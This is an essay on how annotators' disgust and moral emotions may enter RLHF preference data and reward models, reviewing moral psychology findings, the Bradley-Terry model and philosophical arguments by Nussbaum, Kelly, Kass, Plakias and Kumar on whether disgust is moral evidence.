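# How annotators' disgust and other moral emotions shape preference data and reward models

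## Disgust, moral foundations and training on human preferences

Companies that build chat assistants train their language models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These people are called raters (many papers say "annotators"), and their recorded choices are called preference data. The developer uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

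Raters may work from written instructions, but they also have emotional reactions, including disgust. People can feel disgust at conduct that injures nobody, and some of them judge that conduct wrong. Do such reactions pass from raters into the reward models trained on their choices, and should they? The first question is empirical. For the answer to be yes, a rater must feel disgust, the disgust must change the rater's choice, enough choices must change to shift the reward model's scores, and those scores must change the assistant's behavior. No known study has traced disgust through all four steps. The psychology research below concerns the start of this process, and its participants were students and survey respondents, not working raters.

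### Disgust and the other moral emotions

In its simplest form, disgust is about food. Other animals reject what tastes bad, which psychologists call distaste. Humans also refuse food because of what they believe about where it came from or what has touched it, even if it would taste fine. *The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003), following Haidt's work with the psychologists Paul Rozin and Clark McCauley, describes how this reaction might have become a moral emotion. In this account, evolution first widened distaste into a general protection of the mouth, which helped against dangerous bacteria in food. Cultures then extended the reaction to what people do with their bodies, such as sex or drug use, and later to vices that don't involve the body, such as hypocrisy and betrayal. The triggers changed far more than the response, and a disgusted person still wants to get away, expel the thing or wash.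 People want nothing to do with a sweater that Hitler wore, and laundering a hated person's sweater doesn't make them willing to wear it.

A moral emotion is a feeling tied to judgments of right and wrong. Haidt considers an emotion more moral the more easily people feel it about events in which they have no stake, and the more it moves them to act for others or for the social order. People feel guilt, shame and embarrassment about themselves, compassion for those who suffer, and gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel at someone else's goodness) in response to good conduct. They feel contempt, anger and disgust toward people they condemn.

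In an influential paper, *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999) matched three condemning emotions to breaches of the three moral codes distinguished by the anthropologist Richard Shweder. They matched contempt to community, which covers duty and hierarchy; anger to autonomy, which covers harm, rights and freedom; and disgust to divinity, which covers sin, pollution and the natural order. They gave students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima short descriptions of situations and had them pick the face, or the word, that best fitted an onlooker. For breaches of divinity, the American students chose the disgust face 71% of the time and the Japanese students 53%. The corresponding figures were 57% and 53% for anger faces in response to breaches of autonomy, and 66% and 53% for contempt faces in response to breaches of community. When students chose words instead of faces for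 breaches of community, contempt fell to 28% and 26%, though they still chose it more often than anger or disgust.

The disgust result is weaker than it looks. Only five of the 27 situations in the analysis were breaches of divinity, and three of those involved rotten meat, a corpse and an apple with a worm in it, which would disgust most people even if morality weren't involved. The rotten meat drew the most disgust. Among the Americans, 92% gave it a disgust face, against 40% for shaking hands with someone in an incestuous relationship. But when another group of American students sorted the same situations by moral code, only 11% put the rotten meat under divinity.

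Royzman, Atanasov and colleagues (2014), in *CAD or MAD?*, tested whether people expected to react with disgust to breaches of divinity that carried no risk of infection, such as sacrilege. Participants expected little nausea, gagging or desire to move away, but considerable desire to retaliate, which is characteristic of anger. The researchers concluded that anger is the main emotional response to moral wrongs of every kind. Participants in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* even rated breaches of autonomy as more disgusting than breaches of purity.

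People also say they are "disgusted" by fraud and cruelty. *Different influences of moral violation with and without physical impurity* explains that researchers disagree about what people mean by this. Some think the speakers are angry and using the word loosely. Others think people feel real disgust whenever someone seems to have a bad character, whichever rule that person broke. This is a practical problem for studying raters, because a rater who reports disgust at a response may be reporting anger.

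### The family that ate its dog

Much of this argument relies on a few short stories, one of which is a good test case for preference data. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told it to 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. In the story, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the body and eat it for dinner.

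Interviewers asked whether the family's dinner was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the listener. They also asked whether someone should stop or punish the family, and whether a country where people often did this had a bad custom. The last two questions matter most because they distinguish moral condemnation from dislike. Someone who merely dislikes the dinner need not want anyone to interfere or think the act is wrong everywhere, as someone who moralizes it does.

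Of the adults, 72% said it would bother them to see it, 45% wanted the family stopped or punished, and 36% called the custom wrong wherever people practised it. Among students at the University of Pennsylvania, 10% wanted interference, compared with 80% of adults with less schooling approached in a poor neighbourhood nearby. Those two groups differed by race as well as class, but Porto Alegre, where every participant was white, showed a gap in the same direction (50% against 33%). A developer would therefore get different opinions about the dog depending on which of these populations the raters came from.

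The researchers described the stories as harmless, but some listeners disagreed. For the dog story, 23% of adults thought the family might harm itself, mostly by falling ill, and 10% named some other victim. Still, perceived harm did not explain the judgments well in most groups. Across all their harmless but offensive stories, Haidt and colleagues compared how often being bothered by an act and seeing harm in it each matched the judgment that the act was universally wrong. In the seven groups most inclined to moralize, being bothered matched that judgment in 70% of cases and seeing harm matched it in 56%. In the four permissive groups, seeing harm was the better match, at 66% compared with 55% for being bothered.

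That is decent evidence that people's feelings and moral judgments are correlated in some populations, but poor evidence about disgust in particular, because nobody in the study rated disgust. The dog story might bother listeners because they are angry at the family or sad about the dog.

Suppose a user describes the case to an assistant and asks whether the family did wrong. In response A, the assistant answers that the family harmed nobody, though many people would find the meal disgusting. In response B, it answers that the act was wrong because it was degrading. A rater has to choose the better response.

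Response A mentions disgust as a fact about people, while Response B offers a reason from Shweder's divinity code. Most people give other kinds of reasons. When Haidt and colleagues sorted their participants' explanations, appeals to disgustingness, dignity, sin or the natural order made up only 12% of the adults' answers. These appeals were the most common explanation for only one story, which was about sex with a dead chicken. Some participants who condemned an act just restated the rule, with answers like "because it's wrong to eat your dog". A rater might therefore agree with Response B's verdict but find its reason odd.

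### Moral foundations and the questionnaires

In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph built findings like these into moral foundations theory. They proposed that moral judgment rests on several distinct kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which some authors call sanctity. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the theory's four commitments: some foundations are innate, culture shapes them, moral judgments are often quick and automatic, and there are several moral principles, which can conflict. In the version that Graham and colleagues published in 2013, each foundation responds to a problem from the evolutionary past. For purity, the problem is communicable disease and the characteristic emotion is disgust. Purity's original triggers were waste products and diseased people, and its modern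 ones include immigration and unconventional sex.

Purity itself has a broader definition. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, describe it as intuitions about "avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation". (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the sort of society that supplies most participants in psychology.)

Researchers usually measure the foundations with the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham and colleagues published in 2011. In one half, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate their agreement with moral statements. One of the purity statements, "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed," closely matches the dog case. Because this statement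 includes the word "disgusting", a correlation between MFQ purity scores and disgust comes partly from the wording.

People in different countries used the MFQ's items differently, which made their scores hard to compare. Atari and colleagues wrote a replacement, the MFQ-2, using data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), which makes six foundations with six statements each. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5, and their score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings. None of the purity statements mentions disgust. One is "I believe chastity is an important virtue," and others concern foul language, virginity before marriage, natural medicines, and unease about an acquaintance's harmless fetish.

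Endorsing purity and feeling disgust are different things, but studies often use one as a proxy for the other. Disgust sensitivity is a lasting trait that describes how easily a person feels disgust. Psychologists measure it with questions about things like rotten food and animal remains. Atari and colleagues found that purity scores on the MFQ-2 correlated much more strongly with religiosity (0.72, or about 52% of variance shared) than with disgust sensitivity (0.40, or about 16%). Disgust sensitivity also correlated with every other foundation, though more weakly, from 0.17 for care to 0.31 for authority.

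Purity scores for a pool of raters would be useful and might well predict labels, but they would not show that anyone felt disgust. A devout rater could choose response B calmly, while a squeamish rater with no purity convictions could feel ill at the story and choose A.

Some psychologists doubt that purity is a single thing. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) reviewed three decades of publications and counted about nine understandings of the term, ranging from respect for God to not eating gross things. They argue that these have mostly one thing in common, which is that none is obvious harm by one person to another. They see no good evidence for a separate mental mechanism behind purity and think that judgments about it rest on perceptions of harm, broadly understood. The theory's defenders reject this, and the dispute is far from settled,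 but the evidence above seems to support the weaker part of the objection, that disgust and purity overlap only partly.

### How a comparison becomes a score

Developers use comparisons when they have no answer key. A program can check a sum, but no comparable check can settle whether the family did wrong. Another reason, according to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, is that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

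1. A language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads them and marks which is better, sometimes on a graded scale. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used eight points and no option for a tie. Most developers boil the result down to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response.
3. The developer trains the reward model on many such pairs, so that it tends to score the chosen response above the rejected one.
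4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

By the fourth step, the raters have usually finished their work. The reward model's scores are used in place of their judgments, including on prompts that none of them saw.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B, both given the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers B is then:

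P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Here exp is the exponential function. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as B's score rises above A's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

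The formula uses which response won, not why. If a rater picks B in the dog case, the record contains the prompt, the two responses and a mark on B. The rater may have felt revulsion or anger, held a religious view about the body, or thought that A avoided the question. Lambert points out that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into one number, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the effects of the interface. People's preferences also drift during and after labelling and depend on how someone frames the choice. Lambert argues from the design of the method and doesn't measure emotions, so the argument establishes only that nothing in the format keeps feelings out of the data. How much they influence it depends on the raters and the items.

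### Three routes from a feeling to a label

Raters' lasting traits are one possible influence on preference data. Some people feel disgust more readily than others, and a rater with high disgust sensitivity might consistently favour answers that condemn, across many prompts and over time. Lasting convictions about purity could produce the same pattern of labels without any feeling of disgust. If traits are the main influence, the make-up of the workforce matters a great deal, because hiring different people would change the data.

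Feelings can also come from a temporary condition, or rater state, such as fatigue or distress after a morning of reading violent texts. Disgust is part of rater state when its cause is unrelated to what is being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. Psychologists call this incidental disgust and dispute whether it shifts moral judgment at all. If it does, one rater could prefer A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their mind about dogs.

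The remaining route is integral disgust, a reaction to the item itself, as when a rater recoils on reading about the family's dinner. Many raters could react to the same item this way, in which case adding more raters would not average the reaction out.

Pairwise comparison complicates this last route. In the dog case, the revolting material is in the prompt, which both responses share. If disgust at the story made both answers equally unpleasant to read, it would not change the label. It has to affect the rater's view of one response more than the other. It might make B's condemnation feel true or A's remark about harm seem cold, but it might also count against B if the rater dislikes dwelling on degradation. Disgust can affect the label much more directly when only one response describes something revolting.

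The routes can also combine. A squeamish rater will probably react more strongly to the dog, and a tired one may have less patience for setting that reaction aside. But even a rater who finds the dinner revolting may choose A, because the instructions favour answers that separate harm from distaste. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

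## The case for keeping disgust out of preference data

The best-known arguments against trusting disgust come from philosophers writing about law and morality, years before anyone trained a chat assistant on raters' choices. Martha Nussbaum and Daniel Kelly accept that people often condemn what disgusts them, but deny that disgust is a reason to condemn it. If they are right, a rater's disgust at the family that ate its dog should not count as a reason to prefer response B (the act was degrading) over response A (it harmed nobody).

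### Nussbaum on contamination

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of *Hiding from Humanity*, Nussbaum (2004) answers legal theorists who wanted disgust to guide the law. One was the English judge Lord Devlin, who held that a society may ban a harmless private act if the ordinary person finds it disgusting enough. Nussbaum objects to disgust in particular, not to emotions in general. She thinks an emotion contains a thought, and people can ask whether that thought is reasonable, as they would with a belief. Anger contains the thought that someone has done a wrong or caused harm, while disgust contains the thought that something will contaminate whoever touches it or takes it in.

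Nussbaum argues that the thought of contamination is usually magical thinking, citing Rozin's experiments. People sniffed two vials of the same smelly substance after hearing that one held cheese and the other feces. Those who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it, while those who thought it was feces found it repellent. People also refuse to eat sterilized cockroaches, or fudge shaped like dog feces even when they know it is fudge. Fear of danger is different, because people will accept a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone. Nussbaum also traces disgust to a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies, but this claim is harder to test, and the rest of her case does not depend on it.

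Nussbaum's other main evidence is historical. People extend disgust from feces and corpses to other people, and she gives a long list of victims, including Jews, women, gay men, people with disabilities and the Indian castes once called untouchable. Anti-Semitic propaganda portrayed Jews as slimy, and as parasites in the body of the nation. In Colorado, campaigners for a measure against local gay-rights laws circulated pamphlets claiming that gay men ate feces and drank blood. In court, the measure's supporters talked about "special rights" and dangers to society instead, and their opponents had to bring up the pamphlets. Nussbaum thinks the campaigners knew that revulsion would not be accepted as a public reason.

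She doesn't claim that people are born finding any of these groups disgusting, and she thinks disgust at Jews came mostly from propaganda. That makes the problem worse, because people with enough influence can teach others to feel disgust at a group they want to degrade.

### Kelly on poisons and parasites

Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, using the theory in his book *Yuck!* (2011). On this theory, disgust combines two mechanisms, one that evolved to protect people from toxic food and another that evolved to protect them from parasites and infection. People readily learn from those around them what to find disgusting, and this allowed disgust to later become attached to social norms and the boundaries between groups.

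Disgust kept its old properties when it took on a role in moral judgment. It makes sense for disgust at food to err toward false alarms, because eating bad food can be fatal, while rejecting good food only means losing a meal. Kelly argues that the same tendency is a defect in moral judgment. So is the sense of contamination, which helps people avoid infection but produces irrational worries about moral taint. He also thinks disgust makes people less sensitive to what others intended and quicker to dehumanize them.

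Kelly calls his position "disgust skepticism". He holds that disgust at an act is not a good reason to think the act is wrong. The act may still be wrong, and a person disgusted by it may have good reasons for thinking so.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers call an argument "debunking" when it undermines a belief by explaining what produces it. Kelly's version has two premises. If a psychological mechanism is "problematic in a relevant way", and people can identify the judgments it influences, they should discount those judgments as far as they can. Disgust is problematic in that way. Kelly admits that he can't define "problematic" in general and expects to have to argue case by case. A version that spells out the problem with disgust is easier to test:

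1. Disgust at an act comes from a system that reacts to signs of poison and disease, and to whatever a person has learned from others to treat in the same way.
2. This system reacts about as readily to acts that aren't wrong as to acts that are.
3. A reaction is evidence of wrongness only if it is more likely when an act is wrong than when it isn't.
4. So disgust at an act is no evidence that the act is wrong.

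Premise 3 is close to a definition of evidence. Disgust is evidence that an act is wrong only if P(disgust | wrong) is greater than P(disgust | not wrong). If the two are equal, hearing that someone felt disgust should not change anyone's opinion of the act. The dispute is about the first two premises.

Some psychologists doubt the evolutionary story behind premise 1. Rottman and Young (2014) question whether disgust has a simple adaptive explanation, since people also report it at sacrilege and other norm violations that have nothing to do with infection. Kelly can accept those cases because his theory allows for learned triggers. But the more learning explains disgust, the less its origin in avoiding parasites matters, and a society can presumably teach disgust at cruelty as well as at harmless things. If raters who report disgust sometimes mean anger, as the findings of Royzman and colleagues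 suggest, premise 1 does not apply to those reports.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Nussbaum supports it by pointing out that many people have felt disgust at interracial marriage and at the sight of disabled people in public, while racism and greed have often caused none. Kelly adds that what disgusts people varies a great deal between cultures. When two groups disagree about a practice and only one feels disgust, the disgust doesn't show which group is right.

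On the other hand, most people find rape and murder revolting too, and neither Nussbaum nor Kelly counts how often disgust is right or wrong. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer reports the reply from defenders of disgust that examples of misplaced disgust prove "too little", because they show that disgust can mislead people but not that it usually does. A count would be hard to make because people would have to agree on which acts are wrong, and disgust would matter most for acts on which they disagree. Calling disgust at the dog dinner a false alarm assumes that an act has to harm someone to be wrong. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre objects that this begs the question against moral theories that reject the assumption.

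So premise 2 is unproven as it stands. It seems more defensible to claim that disgust adds little once a person knows who was harmed, who consented and what everyone intended. This holds even for rape and murder, because those facts already establish that the acts are wrong. The weaker claim doesn't settle the dog case, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks disgust is evidence of something those facts leave out.

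Besong's *Being Appropriately Disgusted* offers a counterexample. Ed and his wife enjoy a water-balloon fight, but later he horrifies her by throwing balloons full of urine at her. Only the second act wrongs her, and Besong attributes the difference to disgust. Nussbaum can answer this because she distinguishes disgust as a harm from disgust as a criterion. Ed forced an unpleasant experience on his wife, and anyone can count that against him without feeling disgust. Devlin used disgust as a criterion, to condemn private acts that the disgusted person never had to see.

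### Whether the argument also discredits anger and sympathy

Defenders of disgust also reply that the argument proves "too much". According to Fischer, they say that every emotion sometimes misfires, has some association with serious wrongdoing, evolved under pressures that don't match its present moral use, and varies between cultures. Nussbaum's own examples support part of this. The Roman philosopher Seneca admitted to getting angry when a host gave him a poor seat at dinner, and most people who practised slavery saw no reason to be angry about it. Sympathy also comes more easily for some victims than for others.

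Nussbaum argues that anger rests on claims other people can check. They can ask whether the harm happened, whether this person caused it and whether it matters as much as the angry person thinks. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Julian Sanchez for *Reason* magazine, she said that if someone murdered her child, she could give others reasons to share her anger. People can't give such reasons for disgust. A person who doesn't mind bats can listen to a description of their wet mouths and rodent bodies and still not mind them. Compassion, which Nussbaum also wants to keep in public life, involves the thought that someone is suffering, and suffering is relevant in almost every moral theory.

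Kelly answers that an evolutionary history doesn't discredit an emotion, and that he objects only to particular features of disgust, such as the sense of contamination. In *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014), Kelly and Morar say they make no claims about other emotions, including shame and guilt.

These answers deal with most of the reply, but one of Kelly's own arguments also applies to anger. He imagines a person with "perfectly tuned" disgust, who feels it at every wrong act and at nothing else. Even then, he argues, her judgments are justified by the standard that makes her disgust count as perfectly tuned, not by the feeling. The same would be true of perfectly tuned anger, so this argument gives no reason to single out disgust. It supports a more general rule that a moral judgment needs some reason besides the feeling that came with it. Judgments that come with anger or sympathy will usually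 meet this requirement more easily, because an angry or sympathetic person can normally name a victim.

### When revulsion decides the label

Suppose a developer asks raters which of two responses to a story about eating a dog is better reasoned. One rater thinks A is, but marks B because the story disgusts them and A's calm tone offends them. That label is the wrong answer to the developer's question, even if eating the dog was immoral, because the question was about the responses.

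Another rater sincerely believes that the meal was degrading and that B is therefore correct. This label looks identical to the first rater's in the data, but it accurately records the rater's opinion. To object to it, a developer would need the debunking argument and would have to tell the rater that the opinion lacks support. That is much more contentious for a company than asking raters to answer the question.

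*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check whether labels measure a preference at all before deciding how to combine them, and that labels often don't. The first rater's label arguably doesn't measure a preference, while the second rater's does.

There is some evidence that raters bring such reactions to their work. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images. The task asked about bias, violence and sexual content, but many of the 5,372 optional comments raised other objections, calling images "vile" or "distasteful" or complaining about distorted faces. The researchers concluded that purity, among other concerns, informed raters' views of harm beyond the guidelines. The comments give only some raters' reasons for their safety ratings, since a third of the raters left none,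 and they don't show that disgust changed anyone's choice between two texts. Developers also can't assume that disgust always pushes people toward condemnation, because it moved moral ratings in no consistent direction in the human part of *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026).

Nussbaum's argument was about criminal law, and reward models don't impose criminal punishment. Her point about shareable reasons is more relevant to them. An assistant answers many people who had no say in choosing its raters, and a user who isn't disgusted by the dinner learns little from being told it was degrading.

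### Who might bear the cost

If disgust does get into reward models, it would probably count most against the people and subjects that already attract it. Researchers have documented low scores for some stigmatized groups, but not what causes them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten publicly available reward models score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary, roughly 128,000 to 256,000 answers per model. The models systematically gave low scores to references to certain groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". In one small model "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "rapist" (both −9.31), while "LOVE" scored 4.56.

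Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores are a side effect of training models to be harmless. Names of groups presumably appear often in the hateful text that such training penalizes. In the same small model, "pathologist" also scored −9.25, so a low score doesn't require prejudice against the thing named. It is conjecture that raters' disgust contributed. Any effect on the advice a gay user would receive is also conjecture, because the experiment scored single words.

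The likely harms of disgust in preference data about illness, bodies and food are conjecture, based on how close these subjects are to disgust's original triggers. In a post on a history of emotions blog, Kelly includes people who look feverish or disfigured among the things that humans probably find innately disgusting. A rater comparing two answers about a leaking colostomy bag might therefore prefer the vaguer one, even though it would be worse for the patient. With food, the problem would be unfamiliarity. Fischer mentions natto, a stringy, pungent dish of fermented soybeans that many Japanese people enjoy. A rater who has never eaten it might prefer an answer that treats it as a dare to one that explains how to serve it.

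The effect could also be the opposite if instructions tell raters to reward respectful answers about minorities or frank ones about health. Researchers could check this with the test material in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which covers groups defined by sexual orientation, disability and physical appearance. They would still have to separate disgust from other causes of a low score.

### What the view allows

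Disgust can be kept out of moral verdicts and still be used elsewhere. Nussbaum agrees that it is a useful rule of thumb for danger, and that people whose milk smells disgusting should not drink it. She also supports some laws against disgusting nuisances, such as a stench that reaches the neighbours, because in those cases the disgust is itself something like a harm.

Raters could follow the same distinction. If someone asks what a funeral costs and a response describes how a corpse decays, a rater can reasonably mark it down as unpleasant to read. A rater can also prefer a response that warns the reader before a graphic passage. In both cases the rater's disgust is decent evidence of how other readers will feel, although a nurse asking about an infected wound may not want the warning. In the dog case, the distinction would let a rater prefer the response that handled the details more tactfully,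 but not choose B because the dinner was revolting.

Kelly also concedes in a footnote that excluding disgust from morality means giving up what could be a useful heuristic and a powerful source of motivation. He judges that disgust's false alarms and its tendency to dehumanize people outweigh these benefits. For preference data, that judgment would depend on how often disgust helps raters notice real faults they would otherwise miss.

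## The case for treating disgust as moral information

People who defend disgust disagree about what it is good for. Leon Kass thinks revulsion can express an understanding that people can't fully put into words. Alexandra Plakias and Victor Kumar make a narrower claim, that disgust is a fitting response to some wrongs, much as fear is to danger. Haidt and Shweder's claim is about morality more than disgust. They hold that people who treat only harm and unfairness as moral matters are following one culture's outlook. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

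### Kass on revulsion and reasons

In 1997, soon after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, Kass, a physician and professor at the University of Chicago, wrote a magazine article calling for a ban on human cloning. In the longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), he concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thinks that in "crucial cases" repugnance expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples include father-daughter incest even with consent, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. To Kass, explaining the horror of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding seems to miss the point, and he doesn't think people should doubt their revulsion because they can't explain it better.

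Kass calls widespread horror "prima facie evidence" of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to dismiss the horror as timidity or superstition.

For Kass, such a reaction is reliable only if it responds to the violation of something people "rightfully hold dear". He gives no explicit test for this, but his essay suggests two. The first is whether the reaction is widely shared. He points out that believers and atheists, humanists and scientists, including the scientist who created Dolly, all recoil from cloning. The second is whether people can give at least part of a reason for the reaction. Kass argues that a clone would be the twin of his own "father", would live with a genotype that someone had already lived with, and would be a product of other people's designs. He can't use a third test, whether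 the revulsion fades as people get used to a practice, because he thinks people can get used to terrible things.

Widespread disgust is good evidence that an act is wrong only if people react independently. Suppose people are 1.5 times as likely to feel disgust at a wrong act as at an innocent one. If ten people react independently and all feel disgust, the odds that the act is wrong rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. If all ten learned the reaction from the same source, the factor stays at 1.5. People learn much of their disgust from those around them, so agreement within one society is much weaker evidence than it seems.

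The dog dinner does poorly on both tests. It bothered most of the adults whom Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed, but far fewer thought it was wrong everywhere, and some who condemned it gave no real reason. Kass's view therefore gives response B (the act was degrading) less support than one might expect.

### Plakias and Kumar on wrongs that spread

Kelly considers worries about moral contamination irrational. Plakias replies that bad conduct does spread, because people imitate one another. Someone who sees others drop litter or jump a queue becomes more likely to do the same. In *The Good and the Gross* (2013), she suggests that the best case for disgust is that it tracks this social contagion. Whether disgust is appropriate would then depend on whether the act is immoral and likely to spread, and she leaves the question of immorality to ethics.

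In a later paper, Plakias argues that people feel disgust at an act they have already judged wrong, so the disgust isn't evidence of wrongness for them. Instead, it keeps them from copying the act, punishes the offender and warns onlookers. Plakias considers disgust fitting when the act breaks a norm the disgusted person endorses and the breach is contagious. For example, disgust at people who don't recycle is fitting in a town with no rule requiring it, but not in a town that fines them, because their failure is less likely to spread there. Homosexuality isn't contagious, so disgust at it isn't fitting even in people who condemn it.

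Researchers can measure whether a behavior spreads. Plakias also recommends setting aside wrongs that are physically revolting, such as gory murders, because the gore alone would explain the disgust.

Fischer objects that how easily a wrong spreads is a poor guide to whether it disgusts people. Hiding tips from the tax office, taking office supplies home and using plastic bags all spread easily, yet hardly anyone finds them disgusting. And people would condemn a brutal rape and murder just as strongly if they were sure nobody would imitate it. Plakias can explain some of the mismatch by arguing that punishment makes many wrongs less contagious, but this doesn't explain the plastic bag case.

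In *Foul Behavior* (2017), Victor Kumar argues that disgust fits a smaller class of wrongs: cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, which he calls "reciprocity violations". Bollard sets out the reasoning in *Is There Such a Thing as Genuinely Moral Disgust?* (2021). Most people refrain from hurting others without needing an example to follow, but they obey rules against cheating only as long as others do. In laboratory games where players can pay into a shared pot or keep their money and still collect a share, free riding spreads quickly. Cheats therefore damage trust well beyond their immediate victims. Disgust limits the damage by making people avoid cheats and alerting others to them. In a passage reproduced in Journal Entries' *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar* (2021), Kumar adds that liberals and conservatives share these norms.

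On this view, disgust is reliable when somebody has abused a shared expectation of trust, which an observer can check without feeling anything. Swindling a pensioner meets this condition, but the family that ate its dog cheated nobody, unless one thinks they betrayed the dog.

Bollard doubts that the emotion is disgust. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Kumar takes reactions to stingy offers as evidence of disgust, but a large study by Pillutla and Murnighan found that anger was the best predictor of rejection. In another experiment, people who punished an exploitative partner felt satisfied only if the partner acknowledged deserving it, which would make little sense if they were reacting to the partner as a contaminant. Bollard allows that some other account of moral disgust might succeed,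 and mentions newer evidence that people feel disgust at signs of bad character even when nothing bodily is involved.

Bollard's objection matters less for preference data than for Kumar's theory. If Bollard is right, a rater who calls an exploitative response "disgusting" is angry rather than disgusted, but the anger is still a reaction to a real wrong.

### Haidt and Shweder on one culture's outlook

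Shweder's three moral codes correspond to different ideas of what a person is, according to Jensen, who developed the scheme with him. Someone who thinks of people mainly as individuals with rights may not object to the dog dinner. Someone who thinks people belong to a sacred order may believe that the family degraded itself, even if no one was hurt. Haidt (2008), in *What Makes People Vote Republican?*, argues that American liberals overlook this second kind of morality. For many people, he writes, morality also involves binding groups together and living "in a sanctified and noble way".

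This has plenty of support as a description of what people moralize. But that doesn't make purity judgments correct, and Bollard points out that Haidt's broad account of morality is meant only as a description. A pluralist (someone who thinks there are several basic moral values) needs a further argument to defend purity judgments. The usual one is that there is no neutral way to leave purity out, because a rule that counts only harm and fairness depends on a theory of what morality is, which many religious people reject.

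This step seems right, but it shows only that someone who excludes purity needs a justification, and there may be one. One possible justification is that concern for harm and fairness is common ground across cultures. *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, a textbook chapter, reports that children in the United States, India, China, Turkey and Brazil all think that fairness matters and that hurting people is wrong. If so, these concerns aren't peculiar to the West. A developer could stick to them without making the disputed claim that nothing else counts. A devout person might reply that this common ground leaves out what they care about most.

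For a pluralist, a purity reaction is reliable when it expresses a standard that the person's tradition upholds and the person endorses on reflection. One could check by asking the person again when they are calm, by asking others in the same tradition (including those the standard burdens), and by seeing whether people who hold the standard apply it to themselves. Revulsion at natto would normally not count as reliable, because people who gag on it rarely think eating it is wrong.

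### Interracial marriage

Many white Americans once felt about interracial marriage roughly what Kass feels about cloning. Their revulsion was strong, immediate and widespread, and they could give partial reasons for it, citing nature, lineage and the good of the children, which are much the same things Kass appeals to. They could not have learned from the feeling itself that they were mistaken, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust the feeling now.

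Kass can answer that he never called revulsion infallible. He treats it as prima facie evidence, which can be rebutted, and critics of the old marriage laws did rebut it by showing that the marriages violated nothing worth protecting. That reply is fair, but Kass's rule still puts the burden of proof on the couples, who would have had to justify their marriages while other people's disgust counted as evidence against them.

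Plakias answers that disgust sometimes misfires, as anger does when a stranger steps on one's toe by accident. But her later conditions don't clearly class a segregationist's disgust at interracial marriage as a misfire. He endorses the norm against it, and each such marriage may well make the next one easier, so his disgust could count as fitting. Plakias could respond that a fitting emotion doesn't justify the norm behind it. That is true, but then fittingness can't be used to decide which norms to keep.

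Kumar explains most clearly why disgust at an interracial marriage is misplaced. The couple hasn't cheated, deceived or exploited anyone.

Fischer proposes a more general test, disgust's track record on each subject. He treats disgust as a mental shortcut: if something is disgusting and "we" wouldn't do it, then it is wrong. The shortcut is only as good as the community's norms. Fischer imagines a man, Steve, who is disgusted by gay sex, open relationships and several other sexual practices, but looks for a good argument against each and finds none. Eventually Steve should stop trusting his disgust about sex, including disgust at practices he has never considered. But when dog fighting and factory farms disgust him, he finds good reasons every time, so he may trust his disgust about the treatment of animals slightly beyond what his arguments support.

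This explains how revulsion at interracial marriage could be worthless even if some disgust isn't, but it has two weaknesses. First, Fischer thinks people may assume that their community has good reasons for its norms until they learn otherwise, so a segregationist who had never heard a serious challenge might have been justified. Second, the test's result depends on how one groups the cases. The dog dinner could belong with the treatment of animals, where Steve's disgust has been reliable, or with food taboos, where many people's disgust has just followed local custom.

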